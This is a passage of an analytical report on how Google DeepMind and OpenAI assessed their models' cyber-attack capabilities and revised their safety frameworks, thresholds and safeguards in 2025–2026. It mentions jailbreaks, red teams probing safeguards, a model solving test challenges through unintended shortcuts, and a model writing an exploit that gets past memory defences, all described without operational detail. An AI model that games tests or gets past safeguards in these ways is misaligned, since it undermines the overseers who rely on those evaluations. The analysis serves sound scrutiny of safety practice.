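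Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that Google "sharpened" its CCLs to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. They do not explain why Autonomy 1 disappeared. Google may have decided that attacks on weakly defended organisations are not severe enough individually, although many cheap attacks could together cause severe harm. Whatever the reason, Google no longer had to defend the verdict that its tests supported least well.

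Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, attackers attempt a certain attack ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $10 billion in damage with each success, so the expected harm is $5 billion a year. A model that halves the cost of the attack might lead to 20 attempts a year, and if it also raises the success rate to 10%, the expected harm becomes $20 billion a year. The model would add $15 billion a year in expected harm even though it falls far short of a tenfold cost reduction.

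Conversely, a model could reach the old CCL while adding little or no expected harm. For example, if only states that fear retaliation are interested in an attack, a model could meet that threshold by making the attack ten times cheaper without leading to any extra attempts.

The new definition is therefore stricter in some cases and looser in others. It is closer to what the framework is meant to prevent, since lower costs matter only because of the harm they lead to. But it also requires more judgement, because Google has to estimate how many attackers would use the savings and how often they would succeed. It has not published such estimates for any model. The framework also gives no figure for "severe", so a reader cannot tell whether $15 billion a year would be enough. OpenAI does give a figure, hundreds of billions of dollars.

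Google also changed the baseline from the AI tools of 2024, which it used in version 2.0 to measure uplift, to a world without generative AI, which it now uses to assess misuse risks. In this respect the new CCL is easier to reach, because the help that older models gave attackers now counts towards it.

The "CCL not reached" results from August 2025 and November therefore refer to different versions of the CCL. The alert threshold may have changed too, since it depends on the CCL. Google says that Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet an alert threshold under the new framework, but it has not published the new alert score either. The test scores are a better guide to how the models changed, though they also have problems.

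### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the company's most detailed published cyber assessment of a model after Gemini 2.5. Google's staff had studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. For each attack, one or two experts estimated how much each of seven phases had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google used these estimates to interpret the test results, so cost reduction remained part of the method even though the definition no longer included it.

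Google retired its older suite, which by then added little information, and focused on the newer benchmark's 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and judged that the model could probably have solved both as intended. Google counted both as solved, which is the cautious choice in a test for dangerous abilities. Without them, the score would be 9 of 12, still well above any score Google had reported for an earlier Gemini model.

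The benchmark was nearly saturated, with one hard challenge left unsolved. Google had expected this and worked with the same outside company on a second set of 13 challenges. The old challenges test single bottlenecks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, while each new one simulates a whole attack. The model might have to scout a target, exploit a vulnerability, map the network behind it and exploit a second vulnerability. The new set covers all seven kinds of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues had identified.

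Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish. Google DeepMind calls these results preliminary but relies on them to conclude that the model was below the CCL.

The switch to a harder test is reasonable in principle. Solving isolated challenges is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be dangerous, so a score of 11 out of 12 could not by itself show that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the CCL. The old challenges left out chaining several steps, which is part of most serious attacks. Google also says that it developed the new set because it expected models to saturate the old one, which is more credible than creating a harder test after seeing an unwelcome score.

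Still, Google changed how it described the old challenges. In August it presented them as representative of real-world difficulty and ruled out the CCL because of Deep Think's failures on them. In November it said that they tested only individual tasks and that solving them was not enough to reach the CCL. Both descriptions can be true, since a challenge can be as hard as professional work while covering only a small part of it. But a reader of the August card would have expected a model that solved nearly all of them to be at or near the CCL.

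More seriously, the new test measures the wrong thing for this CCL, or at least only part of the right thing, because Uplift 1 concerns help to human attackers. If a model always completes three of the four stages in a simulated attack but never completes the other, it scores zero on that challenge. It would still save a hacker who can do the missing stage most of the work.

Google itself made this argument about its older suite in the spring, and its Gemini 3 Pro report still says that partially automating key skills can reduce the resources an attack requires. By that reasoning, the score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone, but much weaker evidence about how much it could help someone else. The number of stages the model completed in each challenge would have been more informative, but Google did not publish it. Google said it hoped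 to release more details of the new benchmark later.

The sample is also small. If the 13 challenges were a random draw from all attacks of this kind, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 23% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as well-defined uses of tools and basic reverse engineering, but struggled more with hard tasks. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's own results, as the company said. But faster work on routine tasks is also a form of uplift, and Google DeepMind does not say how much time it would save an attacker.

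The verdict may well have been correct. A model that never completes a simulated attack probably leaves human attackers with the most difficult parts, which tend to be expensive. But the published case for the verdict is weaker than the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had failed most of the individual tasks too. Three months later, OpenAI faced similar uncertainty and made the opposite choice, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

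By this point, outsiders could learn very little from the alert itself. Solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges had been enough to trigger it, and it still applied at 11 of 12, so the statement that a model "reaches the alert threshold" could describe either result.

### Why Gemini 2.5 went from 4 to 6

Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for "Gemini 2.5 models". The model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had both reported 4 of 12. Google does not explain the difference or say in the text which Gemini 2.5 model solved 6.

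The most likely cause of the increase is more attempts per challenge. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The Deep Think card lists 50 attempts per challenge for versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May and June, while the Gemini 3 Pro report lists 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model succeeds at a challenge in 1% of its attempts, it has a 39% chance of solving it within 50 attempts and a 63% chance within 100, so two extra solves would not be surprising. A later version of the model could also have been somewhat better. Google's changes to the challenges before August made the benchmark harder, so they cannot explain the increase.

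Google warns against strictly comparing Gemini 3 Pro with earlier generations because it says the newer model had more attempts, longer attempts and better tools. The appendix only partly supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts per challenge, more than Deep Think's 50 but fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100, so the number of attempts cannot explain its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longer attempts and the new tools, which included web search and a program for reading long files, might explain some of that lead.

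Google defends the changes by arguing that measuring the newest model accurately matters more than keeping scores comparable across models, because older models are further from the CCLs. That is the right priority for a safety decision, but it means that nobody can read the pace of progress directly from the published scores, and the alert system depends on an estimate of that pace.

### "Cannot rule out being at the CCL"

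In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says that it allows a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its tests and threat models. If the company cannot exclude, based on the evidence, that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL", rather than "reached" or "not reached", and applies mitigations accordingly. This precautionary designation is much like OpenAI's, but it does not appear in the text of framework version 3.0.

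Unlike an alert, "cannot rule out" expresses doubt about the model that Google has just tested.

Google had already reasoned this way about Deep Think and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The relevant CCL concerned help for people with few resources who want to build such a weapon. Eight internal and seven external experts tried to get this help from the model. They estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process, though in Google's open-ended tests it did not consistently get through all the crucial steps. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold and that more study was needed to decide whether it had reached the CCL.

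In the meantime, Google DeepMind treated the model much as if it had reached the CCL. It added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, limited how fast people could use it, and set up an automated system that flagged suspicious use for human experts to review. It could also disable the accounts of people who misused the model. Its protection of the model's weights already met the level the framework recommended for this CCL. Before the launch, its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case for these measures.

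Google withdrew its earlier doubt three and a half months later, when the Gemini 3 Pro report stated that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google did not publish the analysis. It had also rewritten this CCL in September in terms of expected harm, and it found that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach even the alert threshold under the revised framework, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm.

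Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the reversal came from new evidence about Deep Think and how much from the new definition. By the time Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, there was some new evidence from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone does. Google took the preliminary results into account but gave no figures for them.

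A developer that acts before it is sure will sometimes be too cautious, so reversing a designation does not in itself show that the designation was a mistake. Google also kept mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro. But a developer that drops a precautionary designation should explain its reasoning more fully than one that keeps its safeguards as strict as before, because a mistaken reversal would leave people less protected.

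Google could have used the same category for Gemini 3 Pro's cyber abilities. The model had nearly saturated the main benchmark, the results on its replacement were preliminary, and a score for complete attacks is weak evidence about partial help. The safety margin is supposed to cover limitations like these. Google nevertheless found that the CCL was "not reached", and did not say how large a margin it had allowed.

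The difference mattered less in practice because Google DeepMind released the model with cyber mitigations "as a precautionary measure" and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. It trained the model to avoid harmful answers and filtered users' requests. The model is allowed to analyse publicly known exploits, discuss defensive programming and answer general questions about attacks if the answer is easy to find online and the user has no specific target. It should refuse to give concrete help with an attack. Teams inside and outside the company tried to get around these limits.

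Google avoided the formal procedure for a model at a CCL. Under version 3.0, the company would otherwise have had to write a safety case for the cyber risk and have a governance body accept it before release. Under the framework, the severe risk from a model below every CCL is acceptable without a safety case.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the end of published scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and reached the alert threshold, but did not provide the uplift required for the CCL. It gives no scores for either set of challenges, and for more detail it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which covers a weaker model. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of the 13 simulated attacks.

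That number mattered more than any other in the cyber assessment. The previous verdict had rested on Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero, so even two or three solved challenges would have required a new argument. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, also criticizes Google for running its safety tests but supplying only a quick summary.

The card usefully includes the cost of running a model in its evaluation. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without its Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power on each answer. After accounting for this cost, Google found that the model did considerably worse in Deep Think mode. Suppose one Deep Think attempt costs as much as ten ordinary attempts, and an ordinary attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Ten ordinary attempts give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success, so a Deep Think attempt is worthwhile only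 if its chance of success is higher than 65%. Google adds that the Deep Think results did not suggest higher capability even at high cost, which matters for attackers who do not care about the price.

In the same card, Google DeepMind returned to the strong version of its premise about the pace of progress, which it had softened in the Gemini 2.5 technical report. The premise no longer applied to cyber because the models had crossed the alert threshold, so Google did extra testing in that area.

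### No Tracked Capability Level for cyber

In version 3.1 of the framework, from 17 April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches a TCL, Google must assess the risk that remains after mitigation and find it acceptable before a general release. A TCL concerns what the present model can do, unlike an alert.

Google has defined TCLs for only two areas: weapons of mass destruction, and a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. It has none for cyber, although it says it may add TCLs for other risks. A Gemini model that has reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL is therefore in the same position as Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Google must draw up a response plan, but no intermediate level determines what the plan has to achieve.

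Cyber looks like a good candidate for a TCL. A model that automated ransomware attacks on small companies could do significant but not severe harm, and Google has had no threshold for such attacks since it dropped Autonomy 1. Defining one would not be easy, because, as the commentary mentioned earlier, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out, Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

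Version 3.1 kept the wording of the cyber CCL but raised the recommended protection for the weights of a model that reaches it from security level 2 to a new "level 2+". These levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups, and may include background checks, round-the-clock incident response and a dedicated insider-risk team.

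Google may now update an alert threshold if a model passes it while its abilities remain far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This could make the alert informative again, since an alert that every new model triggers no longer distinguishes between them, but it could also let Google suppress a warning.

Google also now describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, though it once called them "significantly below". The older phrase fits the record better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold in spring 2025, and more than a year later Google still placed much stronger models between that threshold and the CCL.

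### The Flash models

Google did not repeat the full set of safety tests when it assessed Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its smaller and faster models, in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) bases its argument on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached no CCL. Because the new model showed no material increase in the relevant areas, the company was confident that the model was "unlikely" to reach one either. Google did run additional cyber tests because of the earlier cyber alerts, and found the model below the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, makes the same argument.

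The argument from Gemini 3.1 Pro looks weak on its own. In the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google reports that the model scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Simulated attacks also require keeping a long technical task on course, although programming is different from hacking. The verdict therefore depended on the extra cyber tests, and Google published no results from them.

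Google strengthened Gemini 3.6 Flash's safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The changes covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google DeepMind also trained the model to refuse fewer beneficial requests, which matters to security staff because they ask much the same questions as attackers.

Gemini 3.7 Flash had its own assessment under version 3.1 of the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, reports that the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and that it came with updated safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The cyber entry is two sentences long and gives no scores. Google promised a full report "shortly". In late July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page had listed only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

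### Restricted access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Google took a different approach to a model it had trained specifically for security work. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), published on 21 July 2026, announced a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that finds, confirms and repairs vulnerabilities. Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners at first, through its code-security agent CodeMender, so that defenders could fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them.

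In a test on V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed problems. Ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 with the same number of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. On this measure, restricting Flash Cyber withholds a fairly small advantage over the model already on general sale. How much the restriction hinders attackers depends largely on whether the ordinary model's safeguards stop them from using it to find flaws in the same way.

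Popa and Flynn also report that, in two hours, the model found vulnerabilities in public interfaces of Google's own systems that would let an attacker run code remotely, and a memory flaw in a sensitive service. The model then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard defences, one that randomises where a program keeps things in memory and one that stops a program from running code in memory it can also write to.

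This is one success that the company chose to publicise, and its own security researchers were using the model. Popa and Flynn do not say how long the same work would have taken without the model, so uplift cannot be measured from this case. But the model did more than the old benchmark's example task, which was to write an exploit for a known vulnerability, because it also found the flaws. The case also shows how much a model can do alongside experts, which a score for unaided attacks does not measure.

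The announcement does not state whether Flash Cyber reached a CCL. Under version 3.1, Google may skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if a governance body accepts the remaining risk, even if the model has reached a CCL. Popa and Flynn do not say whether Google used this exception. They expected access to expand over time.

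## OpenAI prepares for High cyber capability in late 2025

OpenAI released the coding models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.2-Codex in December. It called each "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but placed both below High, and it expected later models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On 10 December, between the two releases, it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

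### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls short on consistency

As recently as August, OpenAI's tests had given it little cause for concern. It reported that month that the main version of GPT-5 did about as well on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) as o3, a model released in April, and could not complete any cyber range scenario without hints.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could keep working for much longer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking fills the window quickly because many commands produce long logs. OpenAI trained Codex-Max to continue a task across several windows through a process it calls compaction.

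OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits that are useful in practice, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. OpenAI tests these skills with professional-level CTFs, its cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of web application vulnerabilities. A model must excel on all three tests before it can count as High.

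Codex-Max passed most of the cyber range scenarios but fell below OpenAI's mark on the other two tests. OpenAI put most weight on CVE-Bench. It ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges and gave the model neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws fairly straightforward, so the company scored single attempts to measure how regularly the model found them. It argues that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with attacks on the scale that High describes.

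OpenAI's argument is more convincing for some attacks than for others. An intruder in a closely monitored network may get only one chance. But someone who attacks 10,000 poorly monitored websites and succeeds 80% of the time breaks into 8,000 of them, and the failures matter only if they alert the remaining targets. The definition of High refers to reasonably hardened targets, which favours OpenAI's argument, but it also refers to scale.

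The inference from past attacks also has a gap. If a severe attack requires three skills, the attackers and their tools must have all three between them, but a model needs all three only if it works alone. A model that finds good exploits but makes mistakes could still remove a bottleneck for a team that checks its work.

Irregular, the testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, also evaluated Codex-Max. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular concluded that Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and probably could not automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. However, Irregular had too little time to experiment much with compaction, the model's main advantage, and tested the model largely without it.

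The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review body, found that the model did not meet the criteria for High. It recommended harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards and more care to ensure that outside testers draw out a model's full ability. It also suggested looking for ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the framework's two routes, both of which involve automation.

### GPT-5.2-Codex comes closer

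OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published on 18 December, concludes that GPT-5.2-Codex also lacked the consistency needed for High cyber capability.

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs, up to 12 attempts | Below OpenAI's mark | Best result of any OpenAI model so far; no statement about the mark |
| CVE-Bench, single attempts | Below OpenAI's mark | Slightly better, still below the mark |
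| Cyber range | Most scenarios passed | Most scenarios passed |
| Irregular's most demanding test | 0 of 6 hard challenges | No multi-stage scenario solved |

OpenAI ran each of the 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times and describes the improvement over Codex-Max as incremental. OpenAI does not say in its written explanation what score would have been good enough.

OpenAI had said that Codex-Max fell short of its mark on the CTFs, and it said the same of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model from December. It did not say this about GPT-5.2-Codex, which may therefore have reached the mark. If so, CVE-Bench is the only test on which OpenAI clearly reported a miss. An inability argument should rest on a failure by a wide margin, but OpenAI itself calls GPT-5.2-Codex's performance on CVE-Bench strong.

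Irregular's results support the verdict better, at least on automation. This time Irregular enabled compaction and allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge. On medium and hard challenges only, the model averaged success rates of 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 79% on simulated network attacks and 49% on evading detection. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require it to plan, choose between branches and recover from unexpected changes.

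Irregular also calculated the cost per success, including failed runs, as $5.90 for vulnerability challenges, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks. These costs are small compared with a professional's wages, so an attacker could afford many failures on isolated tasks like these. OpenAI reports no judgement from Irregular about how much the model would help a human attacker, although OpenAI had included one for Codex-Max a month earlier.

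### The rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) illustrates the pace of progress with two CTF scores, 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It does not say which challenges the scores cover, and a change in the test could in principle account for some of the difference.

The tools and the number of attempts probably do not explain the difference between the two models' scores. Both times, OpenAI said it gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools, ran each challenge 16 times, and scored the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts (pass@12). It had rebuilt its collection of challenges in July, before it tested either model.

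The mix of difficulty levels may have changed. In August OpenAI used more than 100 challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level, but in November it reported only the professional ones. If the 27% covers all three levels, GPT-5 had the easier test and the real improvement was larger than the reported one. OpenAI may also have replaced individual challenges, which could have made the test easier or harder.

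Context handling explains a good deal more. OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to ten context windows in its cyber tests and says the ability to sustain long tasks was one of the main causes of the improvement. Irregular's November results fit this explanation, because Codex-Max did no better than GPT-5 without full compaction. The CVE-Bench results also fit. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 percentage points below Codex-Max, and OpenAI notes when reporting the gap that Codex-Max used several context windows.

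Compaction cannot explain the whole rise, though. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes three jumps on one of the company's core cyber tests, apparently the professional CTFs. They came with the earlier programming model GPT-5-Codex, then GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then GPT-5.2-Codex. Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained for compaction, so something else must have caused the first jump, perhaps further training on programming.

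Better context handling counts as a real gain in ability when assessing risk, since attackers benefit from it too. But it also casts some doubt on the August figure. OpenAI warned at the time that its scores were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. For example, an outsider could have written software that summarised GPT-5's progress and restarted it with a fresh context window. Nobody has shown how much of the later gain this would have produced.

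The scores are also a weak measure of reliability. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model with a pass@12 of 27% would succeed in 2.6% of single attempts, and one with a pass@12 of 76% would succeed in 11%. If a model instead always solved 76% of the challenges and never solved the rest, its single-attempt rate would also be 76%. A model can therefore do very well on this test and still lack the consistency that OpenAI requires for High.

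### Planning for High before a model reaches it

OpenAI wrote in the December post that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". This rule guided its preparations but did not change any model's classification. Eight days later, the company released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it classified as below High. The rule gave OpenAI time to build filters, monitoring and vetting, much as Google's alert threshold is meant to do, but OpenAI did not tie its preparations to a particular score.

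Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI gave no date for the first High model. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told the outlet that the company issued the warning mainly because the models can work for extended periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He added that defenders would catch such attacks "pretty easily" in any defended environment. The CVE-Bench test uses the same reasoning, since a model that needs many attempts is easier to notice. This reasoning applies less to organisations whose systems nobody monitors.

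The post also describes High in plainer language than the framework does. Under the framework, a model reaches High if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation. According to the post, a model is High if it can break into well-defended systems remotely by writing exploits for previously unknown flaws, or if it can "meaningfully assist" people who carry out sophisticated, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial facilities.

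The exploit route is narrower in the post, since a vulnerability can be useful to attackers even if the software's maker already knows about it or nobody can exploit it remotely. The intrusion route is broader, because a model can assist an operation without automating it. Critics of the framework had said that its examples left out assistance, and the Safety Advisory Group had just suggested looking beyond those examples. OpenAI does not say whether that suggestion led to the new wording.

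The status of the new wording is unclear. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI quoted the framework and then introduced the plainer version with "Concretely, this means". In the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, it returned to the framework's wording alone. The choice of wording could affect whether a model is classified as High. If the standard is "meaningfully assist", a model could fail CVE-Bench and still meet it, because unreliable models can still assist people.

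OpenAI gave an example of such assistance. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, used Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a critical flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. OpenAI recounts that he first asked the model to identify the flaw from the patch that fixed it, then tried many more prompts, without success. He next guided it through standard security work: setting up a test environment, considering where an attacker might get in, and sending the software malformed input. The model found unexpected behaviour, and within a week the work had uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported to React's developers.

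The case shows that a model can contribute to a real discovery after failing at the same kind of work on its own. OpenAI's three tests do not measure that contribution because the model works alone in them. The case does not show that Codex-Max had High cyber capability, since an expert directed the work and he was not trying to break into a defended system.

### The measures OpenAI prepared

OpenAI was training its models to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse while remaining as helpful as possible for defence and education. It was also refining how it monitored its products for malicious cyber activity. When a request looks unsafe, the company may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. It hired outside red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try to get past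 all of these defences together.

OpenAI planned a trusted access programme to give people working on cyber defence tiered access to enhanced capabilities. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex, it began with an invitation-only pilot for organisations with a clear professional need and for security professionals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. It had not yet decided which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict.

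OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced defenders, who would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. It was testing Aardvark, an agent that helps defenders by searching code for vulnerabilities and proposing fixes, and planned to offer it free to some non-commercial open-source projects. The post also describes protections for OpenAI's own systems, such as access controls and a programme against insider threats.

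### The precedent in biology

OpenAI had taken much the same approach to biological capability six months earlier. On 18 June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. A model is High in this area if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful assistance that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards into models below the threshold, such as o3, and used that experience to improve the safeguards.

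In July, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It treated later models the same way, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

In May 2025, before OpenAI acted, Anthropic activated the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection in its safety framework, when it released Claude Opus 4. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Anthropic did so because of the risk that the model could aid the spread of biological and nuclear threats.

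By November, OpenAI was treating Codex-Max as High in biology without proof that it had reached that level, but it placed the model below High in cyber. It also weighed mixed results differently in the two areas. OpenAI reports that every model scored below the median expert on a biology test that asks models to find errors in published laboratory protocols, yet it still treated Codex-Max as High in biology. In cyber, a shortfall on a required test kept the model below the threshold.

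Some of this difference has a reasonable explanation. The biology threshold concerns help to novices, and a model can help a novice without matching an expert. Biological risk is also harder to test. Researchers can let a model attack a copy of a real web application, but they cannot let it help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI admits that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions". A developer with weaker evidence has more reason to take precautions. But OpenAI's cyber tests also left important questions open, because they excluded active defenders and human help.

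### What carries over to cyber

The December post repeats much of the biology plan: refusals, monitoring, red-teaming of the complete system by outsiders and special access for vetted users. OpenAI could also reuse its method of announcing that it expected to reach the threshold, building the safeguards on weaker models and having them ready for a stronger one.

OpenAI's biology rule for answering ordinary users is harder to apply to cyber. In biology, OpenAI gives the general public high-level explanations and withholds the detail a novice would need, even when a request might be legitimate. In cyber, much ordinary defensive work requires that kind of detail. OpenAI notes that people who test patches, respond to attacks or train security staff need to scout networks, adapt exploits and use malware tools. An attacker may ask for the same code, and it may be impossible to tell from the request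 whether the user has permission to attack the target.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 5% of the others. It would block 95 requests from attackers and 4,995 legitimate ones, or more than 50 legitimate requests for each one from an attacker. A biology filter with the same error rates would inconvenience far fewer people, because few users have a professional reason to ask for detailed help with dangerous pathogens.

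OpenAI accepted different standards for biology and cybersecurity. In June an OpenAI official told Axios that the company needed "near perfection" in biology. In December OpenAI wrote that no system could guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely harming defensive work. That seems right, but it means some attackers will get help from a High model even when the safeguards work as intended.

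Cyberattackers who have that help also face fewer obstacles than would-be makers of biological weapons, who still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. OpenAI calls that need a barrier, though not an absolute one. Someone with a working exploit needs little more than a computer and a vulnerable target. But a defender who finds the same flaw first can often repair it within days, so early access for defenders can reduce the harm in a way that has no close equivalent in biology.

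Vetted access therefore plays a larger part in the cyber plan. If a company can establish who a user is and what the user does, it can answer questions that it would refuse from a stranger. But it also has to judge thousands of applicants, and a stolen account would give an attacker the same privileges. OpenAI launched the programme with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the warning. On the same day, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber.

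## GPT-5.3-Codex is treated as High without proof

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and, for the first time, treated a model as having High cyber capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. According to the system card, the model had reached all of the canary thresholds, the pass marks on OpenAI's three cyber tests, so the company could no longer rule out High capability.

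Google uses its alert threshold to warn that a future model might reach a dangerous level, while OpenAI applies its canary thresholds to the model it has just tested. The safeguards OpenAI had spent months preparing therefore took effect when it released the model.

### From three skills to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI had used the same argument in November and December 2025 to classify two earlier Codex models as below High. The argument is as follows, with its unstated steps filled in.

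1. Every past cyberattack in OpenAI's analysis that caused severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits of practical use, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently.
2. A model with High capability would therefore have all three skills.
3. A model that has a skill would reach the canary threshold on the matching test. Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) test for exploits, the cyber range for automation, and CVE-Bench for consistency.

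Conclusion: a model with High capability would reach all three canary thresholds.

A High model must pass all three tests, so a model that fails any of them is not High. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, so OpenAI concluded that it was not High. But a model that passes all three may or may not be High.

Passing all three tests is still evidence that a model is High. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are High and always pass, and that a quarter of the other 80 also pass. Then 40 models pass, and half of them are High. If the tests are easier and three-quarters of the others pass, then 80 models pass, and only 20 of them are High. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no probability of its own.

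Both examples assume that High models always pass, which is the only reason a model that fails cannot be High. If one High model in ten fails a test by bad luck, the first example has 62 failures, including 2 High models.

The second step of the argument is questionable because a model can meet OpenAI's definition of High by automating either whole attacks or only the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model that did only the latter could fail the cyber range and be cleared. OpenAI answers that severe attacks by either route have required all three skills. However, its framework counts only harm that nobody could have caused in the same way with 2021 tools, and older attacks may be a poor guide to new ones.

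This gap matters most for models that fail a test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, but the results did not establish whether its capability was High. OpenAI chose to treat the model as High until it could show otherwise.

### Little change on the CTFs and CVE-Bench

OpenAI uses publicly available CTFs and counts a challenge as professional-level only if it requires at least two exploitation steps and goes beyond a textbook example. It again ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. Because the challenges are public, some of the solutions may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score.

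GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on this test, and OpenAI saw no material change in peak performance. But OpenAI's launch post from the same day, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), lists CTF scores of 77.6% for the new model and 67.4% for its predecessor.

OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have used different challenges or a different way of scoring. If the launch post counts single attempts, both results could be correct, because pass@12 hides gains in reliability. When a model's success rate on a challenge rises from 30% to 50%, its pass@12 rises only from 98.6% to almost 100%.

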